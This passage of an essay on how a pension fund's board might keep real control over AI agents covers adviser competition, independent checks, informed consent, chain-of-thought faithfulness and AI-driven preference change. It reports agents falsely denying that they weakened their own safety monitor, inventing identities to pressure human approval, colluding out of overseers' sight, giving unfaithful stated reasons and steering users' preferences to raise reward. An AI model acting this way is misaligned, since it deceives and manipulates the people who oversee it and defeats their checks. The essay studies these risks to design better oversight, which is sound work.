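A board that can't investigate for itself might still learn the truth by letting its advisers compete. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises a 1986 result by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, which is that all the relevant information is revealed if advisers can prove what they say and if, whatever the truth is, at least one of them wants it known. The fund could reward one agent for completed purchases and another for exposing unsound projects. The first would then prove which projects were sound, and the second would expose the rest. Approvals would fall to 30, all for sound projects.

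Agents often cannot prove what they report. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied this problem in 2001, using a model in which a decider consults two experts, one after the other, who know the truth but cannot prove it. If both experts are biased in the same direction, consulting both is no better than consulting only the less biased one. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, and a further round of rebuttal can bring out the whole truth. So a second agent that also gains from purchases would add nothing, however well it argued.

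Competition can even reduce what people learn. Gentzkow and Kamenica imagine two drug companies, each with a 20% chance that its drug works well for a given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well. Each company can either reveal how well its own drug works or stay silent. Their market shares are:

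| | Company 2 silent | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 silent | 25% each | 40% for 1, 20% for 2 |
| Company 1 reveals | 20% for 1, 40% for 2 | 34% each |

Each company sells more by staying silent, whatever its rival does, so patients learn nothing. If the companies colluded, both would reveal the facts about their own drugs and sell more. The problem disappears if each company can also publish the facts about its rival's drug. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that competition is sure to reveal at least as much as collusion if each adviser alone could supply any information that all of them could supply together. The fund should therefore let its agents investigate one another's proposals as well as their own.

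Advisers can also collude by staying silent. When they speak in turn, each may withhold information because it expects that disclosing any would provoke further disclosures it would like even less. Two agents could do this without ever agreeing to, and more easily if they ran on the same model or exchanged messages out of the board's sight. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) finds that consulting advisers with opposed interests one after another and in public is the only arrangement that is efficient, proof against collusion and as simple as possible. The fund's buyer and critic should therefore argue in front of the board, where each can answer the other, rather than send it private memos.

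The opposition between agents has to be real. An agent told to play the critic may have no stake in winning. If one model plays both sides, neither side will raise a problem that the model can't detect. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when proving claims takes substantial resources, extra advisers or better outside information can leave the decision-maker worse off, because each adviser then has less reason to disclose what it knows.

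### Measuring independence

The fund could measure the share of decisive facts that it can check without the agents. A fact is decisive if the trustees would have decided differently had it been false. For 40 past decisions, one person lists the decisive facts, and another tries to confirm each of them through an independent channel. If there are 120 facts, three for each decision, and 96 of them can be checked, the share is 80%. This figure overstates how well the fund can check its decisions, because an agent can steer a decision with just one uncheckable fact. If the 24 uncheckable facts are scattered at random, only about half of the decisions have three checkable facts.

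Whoever makes the list must not work from the agents' files. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, every statement in the file is true, so checking the statements would find nothing wrong. The agent steers the board by choosing which tests not to run. A list based on the file would miss those tests, and the agents could raise the score by filling their files with harmless facts that are easy to verify.

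The agents' own account of what they did does not count as a check. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its agents had falsely denied weakening a safety monitor (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). A stranger's support for a proposal may not count either, since the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an agent had invented online identities to pressure a person into approving its code (Alspach, *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, 2026). Before the fund treats a source as independent, someone should confirm that it exists and find out where its information comes from, because even an honest analyst is not an independent source if she gets her facts from the agents.

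The other measure compares how often a check is wrong when the agents are wrong with how often it is wrong overall. It requires cases where the truth eventually came out. Suppose that in 1,000 such cases the agents were wrong in 100, the check was wrong in 100, and both were wrong in 45. The check was then wrong 45% of the time when the agents were, compared with 10% overall, so it was far from independent. Small samples give very imprecise estimates. If the agents made only ten mistakes and the check shared four of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Refused projects are also hard to count, because the fund may never find out how they would have turned out.

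A low correlation is also easy to get from a useless check. A coin flip is independent of the agents and would catch half of the unsound projects on average, but it would also reject half of the sound ones. The fund therefore has to look at the correlation together with the share of unsound projects the check catches and the share of sound ones it wrongly flags.

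## Whether deciding requires understanding

Accurate information helps the trustees only if they can make sense of it. Suppose the agents propose a ten-year interest-rate swap on €100 million. A bank would pay the fund a fixed 3% a year, and the fund would pay the bank whatever short-term rates turn out to be. A trustee confirms every figure with the bank and approves the swap without knowing what a swap is. Many people would call her approval ceremonial because she did not understand it, but there are four things she might have failed to understand:

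| Object of understanding | In the case of the swap |
|---|---|
| What is proposed | The fund receives fixed payments and makes variable ones for ten years |
| What will follow | If rates rise to 5%, the fund loses €2 million a year and may have to hand the bank about €15 million in cash as security |
| Why the agent recommends it | Pensions are fixed promises, which cost more to fund when rates fall |
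| How the agent works | Its training data come from years in which rates mostly fell |

The person deciding could understand what an action does, why the agent proposed it, or how the agent works without understanding the other two. A bond trader knows what a swap does but may have no idea why the agent proposed one, and an engineer who built the agent may never have heard of a swap.

### The argument from consent

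The case for requiring understanding has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To authorise something is to choose an action under a description.
2. A choice made without grasping the description is not one's own.
3. So approval without understanding authorises nothing.

The first premise is standard in medical ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a patient consents to what a doctor does to him "under a certain description". O'Neill adds in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001) that consent to one proposition does not transfer to others, even closely related ones. A trustee who agrees to "protect the fund against falling rates" has therefore not agreed to "hand over €15 million if rates rise", although the same contract does both.

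The second premise depends on how much a person has to understand. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Millum and Bromwich (2018) argue that consent requires very little understanding. A patient must understand that he is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is being asked to consent to. If a doctor asks to "draw your blood" and the patient thinks she wants to sketch it, his "yes" doesn't permit her to use a needle.

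Millum and Bromwich's harder case is Vincent, who agrees to a muscle biopsy while imagining an ordinary syringe. The doctor uses a much larger needle, which Vincent would have refused if he had looked at it. They reply that two people can understand each other without picturing the same thing, as long as both take the words to mean the same thing in context. Here both take them to mean a medical needle, so Vincent's agreement would seem to cover the large needle, though not a gramophone needle.

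A stricter rule would invalidate a lot of medical research. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent*, note that people in clinical trials often have a poor understanding of the risks, or even of whether a treatment is experimental. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argued that researchers must disclose information mainly to avoid a kind of fraud, so researchers may have to disclose more than participants need to understand.

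That is a plausible account of when a doctor has permission, but authority requires more than permission. In another of their examples, Miguel joins an early trial of a cancer vaccine after his doctor carefully explains the risks. A week later he says that the trial must be safe because she is a doctor. On the minimal account, his consent can still be valid despite this mistake. But the risks played no part in his choice, so he did not decide that they were worth taking.

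There are three legal standards for what a patient should be told: what doctors usually mention, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, or what this particular patient would find relevant. *Reforming Informed Consent*, a 2024 law article, proposes that courts also ask whether the patient understood. The third standard best fits a test of the trustees' authority, which is meant to establish whether their own aims determine the result. The fund could ask the trustees in advance which consequences would change their minds, and test whether they understood those consequences.

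Refusal requires less understanding than approval does. If a patient refuses a safe operation because he has misunderstood the facts, doctors still may not operate against his will. Similarly, a trustee who says "I don't understand this, so no" has used her authority, provided the fund can bear the cost of refusing.

### The minister and the unread bill

A minister may close a railway line on her officials' advice without being able to follow their traffic model. The decision is still hers if she knows which line will close and who will lose their trains, and thinks the saving is worth it. But if she signs a stack of orders knowing only that her officials recommend them, she has chosen to follow her officials. English law would treat both decisions as hers. In 1943 the Court of Appeal held, in a case about a requisitioned factory, that a decision by a minister's official counts as the minister's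 own. That rule establishes who must answer for a decision, but it is little help in judging who controlled it.

A legislator who votes for a thousand-page bill without reading it still helps to make it law, so the argument's conclusion is false if "authorises" means "gives legal effect to". The conclusion is more plausible as a claim about choice. The legislator may have chosen "my party's pensions bill", but if someone added a clause the night before the vote to protect a software company from lawsuits, she helped to enact that clause without choosing it.

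A person who approves a decision without fully understanding it authorises it only as they understood it. If a trustee knows only that the agents recommend a swap, she has authorised whatever they recommend, and so has delegated the decision to them. Delegation can be a real exercise of authority if she understands how much she is delegating and can take it back. When legislators pass a bill without reading it, opponents, committee staff and journalists can still read it and raise the alarm. The swap may lack this safeguard, because it is possible that no human has read the agents' contract.

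### A proof that few people follow

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof like this one as a proof that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic.

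The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs had accepted it. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed, according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

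Understanding has come more slowly. Rubinstein's own 265-page guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality. It reduces that inequality to thirteen further assumptions but does not prove any of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but also does not derive a crucial bound. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

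People now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true without knowing why, and some regret this. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof's special value is that anyone could in principle check it alone, without trusting anybody. Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a result because Lean has verified it is "basically an appeal to authority". He is right, but Lean is an unusually good authority, since anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check.

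They did have to understand what the proof proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The same post found that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. This was easier for the Riemann hypothesis because experts had already vetted its formal statement.

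A formal proof can also pass a valid check even if the explanation that comes with it describes a different proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the formal version of OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written argument.

A program can also check some of the fund's decisions. It can confirm that no company makes up more than 5% of the fund, and no trustee needs to follow its arithmetic. But the agents could put 4% into each of three subsidiaries of the same group and still pass the check. The trustees must therefore understand the rule, much as mathematicians had to understand the theorem.

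No program can check whether the fund should enter the swap, because the answer depends on future interest rates and on how much the trustees fear a sudden demand for cash. A track record is the nearest substitute for such a check, and it works for frequent decisions with quick results, such as small payments. But a ten-year swap may not produce a useful result until half the board has retired. For decisions like this, the trustees need some reason of their own to think the proposal is good.

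### Whether explanations help

The agent's explanation is the obvious source of such a reason. Earlier experiments were discouraging. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. One exception is a 2023 maze-solving experiment listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). In it, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice when they made the advice much easier to check than the maze was to solve.

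Newer trials are not much more encouraging. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how often people followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice. They did so 61.8% of the time with overall advice alone, 63.9% with explanations, and 66.9% with explanations and separate advice for each type of data. The rate rose because people followed the advice more often, and they became no better at telling right advice from wrong.

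If the trial's four groups were equal in size, the figures imply that the advice was right about 75% of the time. People overrode roughly 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, so they would have done better by following all of it. An explanation that makes people follow advice more often can therefore improve results without improving their understanding.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people consulted AI advisers over repeated questions. Without feedback on their answers, participants found an adviser that had been wrong every time as persuasive as one that had always been right. True claims had an advantage over false ones only when the participant was already confident of the right answer. A trustee who questions an agent about a swap is unlikely to have that confidence.

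AI advice may also make people less aware that they don't understand. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to mostly wrong AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers and raised participants' confidence. Paying participants for accuracy only partly restored their caution. This is a problem for philosophers who hold that consent can be valid despite poor understanding, as long as the patient knows it is poor.

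### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Even a trustee who follows the agent's explanation may not learn why it made the recommendation. Many models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. Researchers call the chain faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. In a typical test, they add a misleading hint to a question. In an example from *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), the model changes its answer to match the hint, but its written reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint.

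*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews several such results, including one from 2025. It also describes 2026 work in which models kept writing out reasons long after settling on an answer. The findings are less discouraging for difficult tasks, since other work from 2025 found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer.

A fund can test an agent's stated reasons without looking inside the model. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists methods such as inserting a mistake into the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. *Position* (2026) describes altering the facts the model called decisive. If an agent says it refused a pensioner's claim because a letter had no date, the fund can add a date and run the claim again. A second refusal suggests the missing date was not the real reason, although the agent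 may have had two sufficient reasons and mentioned only one.

An unfaithful explanation can still contain a good argument. If the agent recommended the swap because of a quirk in its training, but correctly explains that falling rates would make pensions more expensive, a trustee can check that argument and adopt it as her own. The agent's real reasons matter more when she needs to work out what it left out or predict what it will do next time.

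### How overseeing agents wears down understanding

A board that understands its decisions today may no longer understand them after two years of working with the agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared to take over in the rare emergency that requires it.

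When people use AI agents, they lose practice at gathering evidence and weighing alternatives, and their attention drifts. They then rely on shortcuts, such as treating fluent prose or citations as signs of accuracy. Experienced programmers have relied on an agent's plan to predict what it will do. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, developers train the agents on those approvals, and the agents produce more such summaries, which reviewers check even less carefully.

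The decline in skill is better supported than the loop, which remains a hypothesis. Much of the evidence comes from other kinds of automation, programmers' accounts of their own work, and early studies, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. This difference makes oversight harder, but it doesn't prove that people can't learn to do it.

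They propose six groups of remedies, which the fund could apply like this:

| Remedy | At the pension fund |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Trustees record their own view before they see the recommendation, and say what evidence would change it |
| Decision design | Agents ask for approval only where judgement matters, and present related actions together |
| Behavioural monitoring | The fund tracks falling review times and plants known errors |
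| Training and exercises | Trustees regularly prepare decisions without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Trustees take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | Reviewers have the right expertise, gain nothing from approval and get credit for scrutiny |

Practice without AI is the most direct remedy for lost skill, but if each trustee spent two hours a week preparing one decision from scratch, it would use up a fifth of the board's time. Monitoring takes less time, though Mitchell and colleagues warn that it amounts to workplace surveillance and that people may start working to score well on the measure. Friction may be unpopular, since early evidence suggests that people dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

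### Measuring understanding

ASAHP's *Patient Understanding in Clinical Practice* reports no consensus on how to define or assess patients' understanding, so the fund can't borrow a settled test from medicine. It could still try three tests.

One way to test whether trustees know how the agents behave is to ask them to predict the agents' recommendations in 20 new cases, half of which the agents would approve. A trustee who guesses will get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. The even split matters because if the agents approved 90% of the cases, a trustee could score 90% by always answering "approve". A high score shows that a trustee can predict the agents' recommendations in familiar kinds of cases. She may still not know why the agents make them, which she most needs to know in unusual cases.

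Another test is to have a trustee put the file away and restate what the proposal would change, who could lose from it, and how the fund could withdraw. Someone with a good memory can repeat a summary she doesn't understand, so the examiner should add a question that the file doesn't answer, such as where the €15 million would come from. Even a trustee who fully understands the file will give wrong answers if its facts are wrong.

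The fund could also take a set of files, replace the rationale in half of them with one the agents wrote for a similar proposal, and ask the trustees to find the mismatches. A trustee who misses most of them is not connecting the reasons to the decision. One who finds them all can tell whether reasons fit a proposal, but the agent may still have made the original proposal for reasons other than the ones it gave.

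The agents could coach trustees to pass any of these tests, so someone other than the agents should write the questions and keep them secret. Coaching is less of a problem for the second test, because a trustee who has learned from the agents to state the true consequences of a swap now knows those consequences.

That second test is the closest to what authority requires. A trustee has to know what is proposed and any consequences that would change her mind, and she has to recognise when she doesn't know them. She can leave the agent's workings to others when she judges a single proposal, but not when the board decides whether to appoint the agent, because the proposal then includes how the agent works. If she knows that the swap might cost €15 million in cash at short notice, and approves it because she fears falling rates more, she has made a decision, whatever the agent's real reasons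 were. A colleague who can recite the agent's rationale but doesn't know about the cash demand has not decided to take that risk.

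## Whether the humans' preferences are their own

The trustee who approves the swap may fear falling rates because the agents have warned her about them every week for a year. In that case, the agents are carrying out a wish they helped create.

This case could meet all the criteria so far. Outcomes depend on what she chooses, her veto works, her facts come from the bank, and she understands the contract. She also keeps something of value, since the agents would follow her new wishes if a crash or a colleague changed her mind. But if the agents can usually steer what she wants, their obedience is weak evidence that she is in charge, because they would get much the same result by ignoring her.

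### Four ways to change what someone wants

Suppose that in January the trustee rated her willingness to take risks with the fund's money at 4 out of 10. By December, after a year of advice that she welcomed, she rates it at 7. The agents could have caused this in several ways:

| Influence | How it works | In the trustee's case |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Gives her true and relevant facts | She learns that most of the pensions fall due in 30 years or more |
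| Persuading | Gives her arguments that she can examine and reject | The agents argue that low returns would hurt young members more than a crash would |
| Manipulating | Gets around her judgment | The agents praise her bold choices and make her cautious ones seem timid |
| Adapting | Changes her options, and her wants follow | The agents stop offering cautious portfolios, and she stops missing them |

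Information can change what a person chooses without changing what she ultimately cares about. If she has always wanted the best pensions at a bearable risk, a new fact changes only how she pursues them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes this kind of learning from a change in values, which leaves a person's preferences no better informed.

People can be manipulated even if they know about it and understand how it works, according to *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022). The line between persuasion and manipulation is harder to draw. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support their users' agency, deducts points for subtle tactics that steer users away from a stated value, including unsolicited counterarguments. But a trustee should want some unsolicited counterarguments. They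 are worrying if the agent offers them only when she is being cautious.

### Three accounts of autonomy

Harry Frankfurt, the philosopher who devised the Black and Jones case, argued in 1971 that whether a desire is a person's own depends on whether she wants to be moved by it. An unwilling addict takes the drug but wishes his craving did not move him. Gerald Dworkin similarly described autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them. The trustee has thought about her new taste for risk and is glad of it, so on the simplest version of this account it is her own.

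Dworkin saw that someone could also manipulate a person's reflection, so he required "procedural independence", meaning that nobody has subverted it by such means as hypnosis or deception. This addition is sensible, but it means that her endorsement of a change no longer settles whether the new preference is her own, because someone also has to find out how she came to endorse the change.

In 1991, John Christman made the history of a desire central to whether it is a person's own. Roughly, a desire is her own if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to that process, provided that she was minimally rational and nothing was impairing her reflection. Suppose the trustee reads the year's messages and sees that the agents praised her whenever she chose more risk. If she would have objected to this at the time, her new preference fails Christman's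 test, even if she now wants to keep it.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) concerns preferences that adapt to what is available. The fox in the fable cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster contrasted this unconscious adjustment with deliberately training oneself to want what one can get. He also distinguished adaptation from learning, because an adaptive preference should reverse when the missing option returns. If the trustee wants cautious portfolios again as soon as they reappear on the list, she probably adapted to their absence.

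The three accounts give different verdicts on the same change from 4 to 7:

| What the agents did | Endorsement alone | Christman's history test | Elster's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave sound arguments, which she examined | Her own | Her own | Her own |
| Praised her bold choices | Her own | Not her own, if she would have resisted | Finds no problem |
| Stopped offering cautious portfolios | Her own | Not her own, if she would have resisted | Adaptive |

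Christman's test is the most useful of the three for the fund because it can cover both praise and missing options. Elster's test is narrower but easier to run, since the fund only has to restore the missing options.

### Why her endorsement proves little

The trustee's endorsement of the change doesn't settle whether her preferences are her own, because she would judge the change by standards it may have produced. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. But the assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging does. Alice ends up happily eating fast food and approves of the assistant's influence, which would have horrified her at the start.

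Suppose that 95% of trustees whose taste for risk changed through learning would endorse the change, and that 90% of those whom the agents manipulated would too. If both explanations were equally likely beforehand, learning that a trustee endorses the change raises the probability of learning only from 50% to 51%. Finding that a trustee rejects it is more useful, because this raises the probability of manipulation from 50% to 67%.

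Using her January answer would avoid the circularity, but it would let her earlier self overrule a later self who may know more. A better method is to ask her in January which kinds of influence she would accept. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) calls such preferences "preference-change preferences". She might accept arguments and investment results as reasons to change her mind, but not praise or the omission of options. In December, someone else could compare the agents' messages with her list. This fails if the agents influenced the list or changed her mind in a way she had not anticipated.

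### Agents that gain by changing people

An agent may change people's preferences because doing so raises its reward, even if it has no plan to dominate them. Carroll and colleagues model this by extending a standard framework in which an AI system chooses actions to maximise its total reward. The reward depends on θ, the person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change θ, so someone has to decide which θ to use when calculating the reward.

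Suppose that each quarter an agent gives the trustee either a cautious or a bold portfolio. With her original preferences, she rates a cautious quarter 6 and a bold one 2. One bold quarter permanently changes her taste, and from then on she rates bold quarters 10 and cautious ones 3. Over four quarters, R(a; θ) is her rating of portfolio a in state θ, θ₀ is her original state, θₜ is her state at the start of quarter t, and θ_end is her state at the end:

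| Preferences that count | Total score | Always cautious | Always bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Σ R(aₜ; θ₀) | 24 | 8 |
| Current in each quarter | Σ R(aₜ; θₜ) | 24 | 2 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 32 |
| Final | Σ R(aₜ; θ_end) | 24 | 40 |

An agent scored by her current preferences gains from the change only if it looks at least three quarters ahead. It gets one bad quarter followed by higher ratings, and after two quarters both policies score 12. An agent scored by her final preferences gains even over a single quarter, scoring 10 instead of 6.

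Carroll and colleagues compare scoring by current preferences to recommender systems that maximise clicks over time. They compare scoring by final preferences to the usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which people judge a response after reading it.

Scoring by original preferences removes the gain in this example, but it can lock in a view that the trustee would have had good reason to abandon. It can also lead an assistant to change people anyway. Carroll and colleagues adapt the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a man who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, against his later wishes.

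They compare eight scoring rules and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious. One of the overly cautious rules allows a policy only if every version of the person would like it at least as much as having no AI system. If the fund would stay cautious without the AI system, that rule forbids even one bold quarter, because the original trustee would object.

The fund cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the influence is bad. The table would look the same for a trustee who feared shares because of a simple mistake, which a quarter of bolder investing corrected. To tell the two cases apart, the fund has to know how her preferences changed.

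### How far AI moves opinions

A short conversation with a language model can change people's political opinions considerably. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. On average, the conversations lasted nine minutes and moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who initially disagreed. In a follow-up on one of the models a month later, 36–42% of the effect remained.

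Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than a point. Telling models to supply facts and evidence worked best, but this did not always inform people, because about 30% of the claims in the most persuasive conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. People may not notice the inaccuracies. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the share of false claims barely correlated with people's sense that their partner had lied.

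In that later study, AI also moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. But its effect faded from 12.9 points immediately afterwards to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

The best evidence on covert influence shows almost no effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people, some of them to a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, the chatbot had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation.

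The effect was small partly because 40% of the people assigned to the covert chatbot never saw it mention the subject. Even if the whole effect fell on the other 60%, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations. The result is reassuring about ordinary chatbots, but less so about the fund's agents, which discuss investment risk with the trustees every week.

A pension experiment comes closer to the trustee's situation. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to invest a hypothetical pension balance, showed them either a bold or a cautious AI recommendation, and let them revise their choices. About 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried over into the final portfolios, but the two groups reported similar tolerance for risk afterwards. One piece of advice can apparently change a choice without detectably changing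 the person's tolerance for risk, though a year of advice might do more. Choi and colleagues asked about risk tolerance to check that the groups were comparable, not to test whether advice changes it.

### Writing with an AI's words

Agents that draft the trustees' statements may influence what the trustees believe. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an AI assistant that favoured one side. According to *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), those who used it were twice as likely as people who wrote without AI to produce a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. Their answers to a later survey also shifted towards the assistant's view.

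*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports similar shifts in attitudes in two experiments with 2,582 people, most of whom had not noticed the bias in the suggestions. Warning people before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*.

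*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) draws on interviews with 19 people who had written with AI and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. The writers had not noticed any influence from the AI and felt fully in control, because they could always edit the final text. A trustee with a veto might feel in control for the same reason.

People may accept a distortion even when they notice it. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* that writers objected to many of the ways AI changed how they and their opinions came across, but still preferred the AI-assisted text when they knew about the changes.

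### When users are satisfied

Experiments show how AI can affect people's opinions, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They defined a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. An AI model rated each conversation for its potential to cause any of these.

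Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, involving distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions against the user's values in 0.018%, but no cases of distorted value judgments. The absence of such cases is hard to interpret because their method relied on signs such as regret within the same conversation, and someone whose values had shifted might feel no regret.

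People can also be satisfied with bad financial advice. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) reports that people trusted an extroverted AI adviser more than a conscientious one, although the extroverted adviser gave worse advice. The trustee's satisfaction with a year of advice is therefore not a reason to think the advice served her.

### Advisers, teachers and friends

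People's preferences can be their own even when advisers, teachers and friends have shaped them. Everyone, including trustees who had never used AI, would fail a test that required uninfluenced preferences.

This objection rules out a test based on influence alone, but not one based on the kind of influence. A good teacher gives reasons that a student can later reject, and most people have several teachers and friends who disagree. If all five trustees get most of their advice from agents built on one model, the agents may push them all in the same direction, leaving no trustee outside that influence to notice it.

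The agents' obedience is also part of the evidence that the trustees are in charge. We don't cite a friend's obedience as proof that you run your own life, so it matters less if the friend changed your tastes. A human consultant who shaped a board's wishes and then carried them out would raise the same doubt as the agents do, so the objection is a good reason to apply the criterion to human advisers too.

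### Testing for induced preferences

When the trustees write down their aims before seeing any of the agents' work, they should also record their tolerance for risk, without AI writing help. The record can still mislead if trustees later stick to it only to appear consistent.

A change in one trustee's answers proves little, because people's answers vary anyway. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which a third of people moved by two or more points on a ten-point risk scale within six months. If half of those moves were upwards, there is about a 60% chance that at least one of five trustees' scores would rise by two points or more even with no agents involved. Asking the trustee whether she meant her new answer is a useful first check. When Bakshi and colleagues had AI advisers ask simulated clients this, the effect of a mistaken answer on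 the recommended share of stocks fell from 33.5 percentage points to 1.9.

Comparing the trustees with those at funds without agents helps separate the agents' influence from the markets'. If the average rating rises over a year by 1.8 points at funds with agents and by 0.8 at similar funds without them, the agents' estimated effect is one point. If individual changes have a standard deviation of two points, a reliable test needs about 63 trustees in each group, or 13 boards of five. It needs more if trustees on the same board influence one another.

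Another comparison is between funds that use different models. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that models have different default attitudes to risk, with Llama more cautious and GPT moderately aggressive. If trustees' attitudes to risk drift towards the default of whichever model their fund uses, the markets are unlikely to be the cause.

A month with the agents switched off is probably too short a break before asking the trustees again. In one persuasion study, over a third of the effect remained after a month, and in the other, about 15% remained after five to ten months. If a trustee's rating falls back during a longer break, her preference depended on continued advice. This does not prove manipulation, since people also forget good arguments.

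Finally, the fund should check whether the changes favour the agents or the company that makes them. In a 28-day study by Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, people who talked with an AI about personal subjects every day became more inclined to discuss them with AI instead of a human. Conversations about impersonal subjects did not have this effect. A smaller study, *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes*, found that general attitudes to chatbots stayed largely stable over five days of friendly chat.

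A change in the trustees' preferences that benefits the agents may be justified, because trustees should trust agents more if the agents prove reliable. But suppose the trustees come to want less review, fewer human staff and a longer contract with the supplier, while their views on coal and tobacco stay the same. The fund should then check the trustees' estimate of the agents' error rate against the actual rate before signing the contract.

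## How much people can review, and what checking a sample achieves

Trustees who know what they want still need time to check whether the agents' decisions match it. The five trustees together have fifty hours a week, which gives them only three minutes for each of the agents' 1,000 decisions. If the agents made 50,000 decisions a week, the trustees would have 3.6 seconds for each, enough to read about fifteen words.

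### Half a million lines in eleven days

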